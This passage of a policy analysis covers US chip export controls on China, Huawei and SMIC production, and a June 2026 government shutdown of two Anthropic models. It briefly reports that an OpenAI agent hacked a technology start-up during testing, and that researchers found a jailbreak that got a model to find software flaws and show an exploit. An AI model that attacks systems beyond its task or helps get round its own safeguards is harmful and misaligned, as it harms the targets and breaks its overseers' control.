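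Hacking is closer to what armed forces want. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Two months later, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Epoch found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

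A test score shows whether a model can do a task under particular conditions. Whether the model gives a country a strategic advantage also depends on factors such as how reliably it works outside the test and whether the opponent can fix the flaws the model exploits. A country might gain little from one copy of an excellent hacking model but a great deal from a hundred thousand working at once. Chip controls have the most effect on the number of copies, which test scores do not measure.

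Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive still differ. Anthropic expects it by 2028. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes that the heads of AI companies have been predicting it within two years for a while and have their own incentives. He adds a few years to their forecasts and expects it in 2030 or a little later. The 2026 results make it hard to argue that the technology is still ten years away. They are weaker evidence against Ding's view that armed forces and industries will take many years to use it well.

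### How long a control takes to affect AI systems

A developer needs roughly 6 to 12 months to buy and install a large batch of chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. A ban on chip sales therefore begins to weaken new models after one to two and a half years. It takes somewhat less time to limit how many users a company can serve, because running an existing model requires no training.

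Export controls on chip components take longer to limit production if the manufacturer has stockpiled those components. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. Huawei used much of its stock of foreign memory in 2025. In a September 2026 report on whether Huawei will catch up with Nvidia by 2030, Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026. The control therefore took one to two years to limit production.

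Equipment controls take even longer to have an effect. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. China has been unable to buy them since 2019, but the lack of them did not clearly limit SMIC until about 2023.

| Item controlled | Delay before production suffers | Delay before new AI models suffer |
|---|---|---|
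| Finished AI chips | None | 1 to 2.5 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 4.5 years |
| Chipmaking machines | About 4 years | 5 to 6.5 years |

These are rough estimates, and the figures for memory and machines each come from a single case. Withdrawing engineers and spare parts from existing factories could work faster than refusing to sell new machines.

By these estimates, a new ban on chips in December 2026 would begin to weaken Chinese models between the end of 2027 and mid-2029, and new equipment controls would begin to do so between the end of 2031 and mid-2033. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, tightening equipment controls now is too late to matter, although the existing controls still matter. People who expect transformative AI in the 2030s have a stronger reason to tighten equipment controls, even though they are usually more sceptical of acting early. Thompson's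 combination of selling chips and withholding chipmaking equipment fits a 2030s forecast well.

### What China can make now

SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips before the October 2022 rule. It had started by July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier, according to the CSIS analyst Gregory Allen, whom ICLE cites. SMIC made the chips on older machines by exposing each layer several times to draw finer lines. This technique, called multi-patterning, takes longer and creates more opportunities for defects.

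Allen thinks the controls have mainly limited the quantity of chips China makes. They held SMIC's 7-nanometre production to the "low tens of thousands" of wafers a month, when it had planned on hundreds of thousands. Each wafer is a silicon disc that yields many chips. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year and 80,000 in 2027. That growth is fast but still falls short of SMIC's original plan.

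SMIC's chips are also expensive to make. An Asia Society essay that argues for tighter controls says SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than that of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and that SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, is about a third of TSMC's. If the higher cost is per wafer, each working SMIC chip costs more than four times as much as one from TSMC.

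Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In total computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch's range.

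Even these figures overstate what Chinese industry can produce on its own. Epoch estimates that about 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and another 80,000 on newly smuggled memory. Half of the total will use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. This memory suits some stages of running a model better than others.

Memory is the main bottleneck now, but more memory alone would not let Huawei match Nvidia. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine times. Using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would therefore produce about 1 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2028 (11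 × 9 = 99). If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made, it would still reach only about 11 per cent.

The lack of EUV machines explains much of the difference in performance. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch doubts that China will have its own EUV machines before 2030, and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least then. Huawei does better at connecting many chips into one system, and has linked 384 in a single high-speed group, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

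*China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, reached a similar result using assumptions it considered very generous to Huawei. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch now thinks Huawei did make 800,000. Analysts had evidently underestimated Huawei's production, but Nvidia's was growing so quickly that the error made little difference to the comparison.

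Huawei has kept beating its own schedule. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months, but that it admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

The most optimistic forecast for China comes from the investment research firm Bernstein. According to Forkast, Bernstein expects Chinese companies' share of the domestic AI chip market to grow from 17 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2027, and domestic capacity to exceed demand in 2028. But market share can rise without production growing. Suppose Chinese companies supply 17 chips and foreign companies supply 83. If the foreign supply falls to 14, the Chinese share rises to 17/31, or 55 per cent, although China is making no more chips than before and has far fewer in total. The 2028 forecast is a stronger claim because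 it concerns capacity, but it is hard to reconcile with Epoch's forecast unless Chinese demand stays well below what American companies buy.

Whether this amounts to replacing American chips depends on the purpose of the controls. If the aim is to keep the United States ahead, China's share of the world's computing power matters. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. If the aim is to keep China from reaching a particular dangerous capability, the absolute amount matters more. Huawei's production for 2026 would be enough for almost nine clusters, each equivalent to 100,000 H100s, the size that CSIS gave for the largest American training runs. China can therefore have enough chips to build a dangerous model even if it is far behind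 the United States.

### What happened after the 2007 rule

Some people expect export controls to backfire by making Chinese companies innovate faster. The most detailed evidence for this comes from an earlier, narrower American rule. In June 2007, BIS began requiring licences for certain dual-use products if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they would be put to military use in China.

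Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared importers of the controlled products with a natural comparison group, importers of products that BIS had proposed to control but then dropped. BIS's 2006 draft list covered 77 product codes. After companies objected, BIS reviewed each product's military usefulness, the size of American exports and whether China could buy the product elsewhere. It dropped 18 codes and controlled the other 59.

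The study compares Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with those that had imported dropped products but no controlled ones. It uses a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among importers of controlled products) − (change among importers of dropped products).

Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general boom in Chinese research, cancels out. The calculation also accounts for lasting differences between companies, local conditions in each year, and how fast each company had been growing and innovating beforehand. The data run from 2000 to 2013, excluding 2010.

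| Outcome | Estimated effect of the 2007 rule |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled products from all countries | −55.4% |
| Spending on research and development | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled products | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Employees named as inventors on patents | +30.4% |
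| Related patent applications by domestic suppliers | +361% |

The affected companies could not replace most of the lost American goods with imports from elsewhere. They did more research, much of it outside the restricted fields, which suggests that they were adapting their businesses as well as copying the missing products. Private companies accounted for most of the response. Domestic suppliers of the controlled products, unlike the affected companies, increased their patenting only in the restricted fields.

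The 361 per cent increase among suppliers is small in absolute terms. It amounts to 0.07 extra patent applications per company each year, which implies a starting level of about 0.02. If each supplier that filed did so only once a year, about one in fifty filed a related application in a typical year before the rule, and about one in eleven did afterwards.

The supplier result also depends on supply relationships before 2007 that Liu and colleagues inferred from 2014 tax invoices, because they had no earlier record of who supplied whom. Some suppliers in those invoices may have won their customers because of the controls, and the invoices will leave out suppliers that went out of business before 2014.

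The results for importers are more robust. When the researchers matched each affected company with a very similar unaffected one, all the patent results remained statistically significant, but the increase in research spending did not. A second method, which required complete records for every company and so used a much smaller sample, gave effects of similar size but with less certainty. Both patent applications and granted patents rose, so the companies were probably not just filing copies of foreign inventions.

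China could patent more inventions and still be unable to make the missing products, because a chip factory needs thousands of steps to work together at a high yield. The count also includes utility patents, which generally require a smaller inventive step. The affected companies' sales fell by 3.4 per cent relative to the other group's, which suggests that they had not fully replaced what they lost. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

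The chip controls may not have the same effect as the 2007 rule. That rule covered 59 product codes, many for ordinary machinery and electrical equipment, and left civilian sales legal. The controls since 2022 cover some of the most complicated products in the world, and China can buy the machines to make them from only a few countries, which have restricted many of those exports. Companies may try harder to replace these products but succeed less often. But the newer controls affect a much larger market, so a successful Chinese supplier has far more to gain.

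### What China would have done anyway

China has pursued semiconductor independence since 2014 and has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, as the Asia Society essay points out. SMIC's 7-nanometre process resulted from that effort and from earlier American restrictions on particular Chinese companies. Much of the progress people attribute to the October 2022 rule would therefore have happened without it.

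But before 2022, a government programme could not easily make companies buy inferior chips. The controls gave Huawei customers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, the companies Scharre expected to stay with American suppliers. Their orders pay for research and give Huawei's engineers experience with demanding users, which subsidies alone would not have done.

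The overall effect on Chinese technology could still be negative. *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2026) presents a model of trade in which countries learn from the goods they import and companies decide how much research to do. In the model, American export controls slow technological progress in both China and the United States. China learns much less from abroad, and American companies do less research.

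This is compatible with the findings of Liu and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. Comparing two groups of Chinese companies shows whether the affected ones did more research than the others, but not whether a loss of foreign knowledge slowed both groups. If the controls made affected companies 40 per cent more inventive than the others but left both groups less inventive than they would have been with open trade, the 2007 study would show only the 40 per cent difference.

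Nobody has measured how many years sooner China will become independent because of the 2022 controls. The evidence suggests that the controls sped up the growth of Huawei's business and slowed SMIC's manufacturing. The four-year difference in the invented example, from 2038 to 2034, could therefore be too large or too small. It might even be negative, because withholding chipmaking machines may delay Chinese independence by more than the loss of American chips hastens it.

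### How far Chinese models trail American ones

China trails the United States by much more in chips than in models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on an index that combines many tests. The gap in models has ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's testing centre gets a similar figure. CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI adapted a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

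p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI chose the θ and δ values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. It then converted ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results make the gap look smaller. CAISI calculates that the model was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to publish. DeepSeek estimated three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's own, larger estimate is more trustworthy because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them secret, so developers could not train for those.

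The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, which may understate the gap because scores on easy tests bunch together near the top. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 by 96 to 90 per cent on a widely used set of science questions, but by 78 to 44 on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

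The same thing happened with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models and cost 40 per cent less. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American testing institutes, then found it significantly worse than the best models at hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that its overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models.

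The gap may nonetheless be shrinking for models with published weights, and many of the best of these are Chinese. The British institute had earlier estimated that they were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was still 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on another combined index in early December.

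A lag of seven or eight months is short for developers with so few chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, a developer with a tenth of the computing power should be about 20 months behind. Larger Chinese companies have more chips than those two, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference. Distillation, efficient methods and computing power from abroad could explain the rest.

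The shortage more visibly limits how many people Chinese companies can serve. The Asia Society essay reports that Zhipu capped new subscriptions to its coding product at 20 per cent of the previous daily number because it lacked computing power. This supports the part of ICLE's short scenario in which China has good models but cannot run enough copies of them.

A constant lag also matters more as AI improves faster. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, a developer eight months behind has a model that can only do tasks a quarter as long. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the lag may be growing, because American companies now use AI to speed up their research.

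### Observations that would favour each side

Huawei's production in 2027 will be an early test of how close China is to replacing American chips. Epoch expects Huawei to have used up its stock of foreign memory by then, so if the controls work as Epoch thinks, Huawei will struggle to increase its total computing power without more smuggling. If production keeps growing quickly with Chinese memory, China is closer to independence than Epoch believes. A Chinese EUV machine in regular factory use before 2030 would be even stronger evidence, because it would remove the limit that Epoch expects to hold back SMIC for the rest of the decade.

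The lag between American and Chinese models is also evidence, if the tests are private and difficult. If it grows well beyond 14 months while American computing power increases, supporters of early controls can argue with good reason that the chip shortage has finally taken effect. A late-November report in EconoTimes suggested that new American limits on computing power could delay Zhipu's next model until 2027 and double the interval between Moonshot's releases to a year or more. If the lag stays at seven months despite such a shortage, the controls are holding back Chinese research less than Amodei hoped.

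If AI systems keep passing difficult tests over the next few years but armies and industries change little, that would support Ding's view and the case for holding controls in reserve. Rapid growth in the share of AI research done by models would weaken both, because developers can use models in their own laboratories without waiting for anyone else to adopt them.

The price and performance that Huawei can offer customers outside China, who are free to buy from Nvidia, would be a better guide to how close China is to replacing American chips than Huawei's revenue. Rising revenue will not settle the question, because supporters and opponents of the controls both expect it. Supporters think Chinese companies are buying Huawei's chips because they can't get anything better, while opponents think those purchases are funding the development of chips that will eventually be good enough.

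## What happened when the United States controlled an AI model at short notice

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by turning both off for everyone, and the department withdrew the order eighteen days later. Controls on access to a model can take effect much faster than a ban on chip sales, which needs at least a year to weaken a rival's new AI models, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off the same evening.

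### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June in response to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, section 3 of the order requires the national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. They must then design a framework for developers to volunteer unreleased models for assessment. A developer may give the government up to 30 days with a model before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

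An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. According to Lawfare, the White House canceled a signing ceremony hours before it was to begin, reportedly after calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The loudest objection was that the order would slow American developers, but some critics feared that voluntary review would become a licensing requirement.

The signed version of the order disclaims any power to require a licence for releasing a model. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the classified test is what a mandatory system would need. An essay in Just Security argued that the President needed a statute to impose licensing and that the order relied on none. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used an existing statute, ECRA.

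### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners for defensive work, while Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to Anthropic cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn.

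Researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way around some of those safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June. At 5:21 that evening the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

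American citizens and permanent residents did not need a licence. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could comply only by shutting everyone out.

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick partly relented. His letter of 26 June, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

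| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Trusted partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | About 100 approved American organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Approved American organisations, with others to follow |

The number of organisations comes from press reports that Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* cites.

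### How dangerous the flaw was

Sacks, giving the government's side, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic described the jailbreak as a narrow technique that led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one.

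Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried on the single demonstration could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If these results are right, the order could not have denied China this particular ability.

The tests are limited because Anthropic ran them on its own product and they cover only what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5. Officials may have worried about what else a determined attacker could get in the same way, since the underlying model was Mythos. Anthropic replies that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, though it expects someone eventually will.

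Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to DW, Lutnick attributed the withdrawal partly to Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks and computing power for government tests.

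Some people suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. But a week later Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not consider it a security threat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). The government's treatment of OpenAI soon afterwards also suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation.

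### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

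Lawyers had not seen either power applied to an AI model. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, but Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick did not name an item that the two models were needed for.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that weights fit the law better, but that controlling them would have achieved little. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so a control on them would have affected mainly the company's foreign employees, perhaps including the people it needed to repair the safeguards.

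The government therefore had to treat remote use as an export. A remote customer sends a request and receives an answer, without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to call this a "release" of technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS told companies that using software over a network was not an export. It explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that members thought BIS lacked the power to control remote use.

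The government's best answer may be that a rival can distill a model using only its replies. Harvard Law Review compares this with reverse engineering ordinary software. A skilled programmer can work backwards from object code, the version a computer runs, to something like the original source code, yet the regulations exempt object code from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States. The comparison weakens the government's legal case, although distillation is a real problem in practice.

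Rozenshtein suggests that a single answer might instead count as controlled technology if it contained, for example, information needed for equipment used in cyberattacks. A user who receives an answer has clearly received the information in it. But Lutnick controlled the models, not particular answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use on this basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

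The worldwide scope was also new. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS normally uses is-informed letters to restrict sales to particular foreign customers, often of chips or chipmaking equipment bound for China. The directive used a provision about military intelligence agencies in a few countries to ban every foreigner, including people living in the United States. A possible practical reason is that an intelligence officer could open an account from Canada under a false name. But the regulation requires a risk of diversion to those agencies, and Lutnick did not explain why that risk justified requiring a licence for everybody.

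Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review, which had the letter's text, was more doubtful. It also considered whether the Treasury could have acted under its sanctions powers, which already cover some cloud services to Russia. But the Treasury cannot use those powers to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

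### Congress and the courts

The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments help decide licence applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their agreement, according to S&P Global's account of the hearing (2026).

That may be enough for section 744.22, but section 4817 has its own interagency and public notice process. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House had asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained twelve questions. The members also asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether the department had judged them all by one standard, whether Anthropic had been given a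 chance to fix the flaw, and what would persuade him to lift the order. If the government had published criteria, it could have answered most of these questions on the first day.

Kessler said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, which he attributed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, because strong safeguards may still fail in a way officials consider serious. Without seeing CAISI's evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether it supported the order.

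Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

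The first legal challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a customer based in the United States with developers in Canada, which sued in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its product, and that the order went beyond what ECRA allows. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, it also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud.

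Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and there is no reported ruling on Legion's claims. Courts usually decline to rule once the government has withdrawn a disputed order, unless they expect the government to repeat it. The legal theory behind the order therefore remains untested, and the department could use it again.

### Who paid for the shutdown

The stated danger came from the intelligence services of a few countries, but the order covered all foreign persons, and the shutdown cut off every user of a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their own systems also lost access. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

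Business customers had to do more than choose another model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to trace every tool that could send a request to either of those models. Because some software adopts a developer's newest model automatically, an American company could have let a foreign employee use a controlled model without anyone deciding to.

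The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad, and concludes that such a ban locks out most of a laboratory's engineers. This overstates the effect, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

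Their larger concern is the loss of foreign customers' trust. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that customers can download and run themselves, and advertised it as free of borders. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Both companies saw a sales argument in the order, though neither could have built its model in response to it, since training one takes far longer than a day.

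Graylin and Rosenwasser also report growth in the use of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. These models made up under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June. It shows that customers had alternatives, but it doesn't measure how many left because of the order. Nobody has published that number or the total cost of the shutdown.

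### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing

On 26 June, the day of the exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to release the model to everyone but limited access because officials asked it to. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

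Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the delay settled whether the government was singling out Anthropic or setting a policy for the industry. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that an order advertised as voluntary had made approval compulsory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already called the June shutdown the worst kind of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release.

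Adam Conner gives the fullest version of the charge in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, and even that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to the steps in combination, because they meant the government was deciding, without a law from Congress, what standard a new model must meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it. Conner argues that without published rules, an administration could give one political party's organisation early access before an election and refuse the other's without anyone knowing.

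The administration completed the voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what this left unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

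The White House rejects the description. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC story, quotes an official as saying that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. It also cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models.

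A licence is normally a permission without which an act is illegal. No known order made it illegal for OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, so the United States has no licensing system for AI models in this sense. But when a congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler, the head of BIS, answered that it had "tools at our disposal" for restricting the models of any company that ignored the order's procedure. This gives companies good reason to regard the procedure as compulsory. Anthropic kept consulting the government about which partners could have Mythos 5 even after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

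The charge fairly describes how two companies had to behave that summer. Whether it describes a lasting system depends on the unpublished framework.

Several of the critics would accept a power to block dangerous models if Congress created it. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. Conner wants any such power to be temporary and open to review by the courts. In July, two House members, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent hacked a technology start-up during testing, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

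### The case from each position on timing

Supporters of early controls can argue that the government acted three days too late. Officials had tested Fable 5 before its release. If they had restricted it then, no customer would have built a product on it, and Anthropic could have arranged nationality checks before the launch. The delay to GPT-5.6 was close to this, since customers had to wait for a new model but did not lose one they were already using.

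However, officials would have had to restrict Fable 5 on suspicion, because Anthropic, the American and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a way to defeat them broadly. It is also unclear whether any restriction was necessary, or how much harm, if any, the control prevented. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak with a harmful result, and the government has not published evidence to the contrary.

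People who favor holding controls in reserve can cite how quickly the government acted. It waited until it saw a specific problem, shut off access within hours and obtained concessions before restoring it. But waiting should work best for exports that consist of access over a network, so the case provides little evidence about whether it would work for chips or published weights.

But the threat worked on an American company that faced criminal penalties and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its success is weak evidence of how China would respond to a threatened cut-off, or of what would happen if a developer refused to comply. Foreign customers lost a service for reasons that had nothing to do with them. Buyers who fear a repeat will look for substitutes, as Clayton and colleagues' model of economic coercion predicts.

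This episode gives the most support to advocates of preparation. The government had a legal instrument ready, or at least one that nobody stopped it from using, but it had prepared little else. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. Officials had no public test for when a jailbreak was serious enough to justify a control, and no stated conditions for lifting one. The government and Anthropic had to settle these matters while the models were switched off.

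Afterwards Anthropic began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could discover it. With such a scale in June, the two sides could at least have argued about the same criteria. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is relevant mainly to the first. The scale would not have settled who was right, and a company selling a model has a reason to score jailbreaks of that model low.

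Better preparation might also have made the control narrower. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5, but a foreign agent with a stolen American identity might have kept using it too. The blanket shutdown prevented that, but it also cut off every legitimate user. A government that wants a narrower control has to decide beforehand how much evasion it will tolerate.

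## How long it takes to make a control enforceable

The Commerce Department could shut off two AI models in one evening because a single American company ran them. A control on chips, however, depends on what buyers do after delivery, often in foreign data centres that BIS rarely visits. BIS can write such a rule quickly, but making it hard to evade takes much longer.

### Rented chips, 2022 to 2026

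The gap for rented chips was publicly known from the start. In December 2022, Rasser and Wolf pointed out that the United States and its allies let companies sell advanced computing services to China unless the seller knew the work was for weapons of mass destruction. The rule that addresses this took effect almost four years later, on 19 November 2026.

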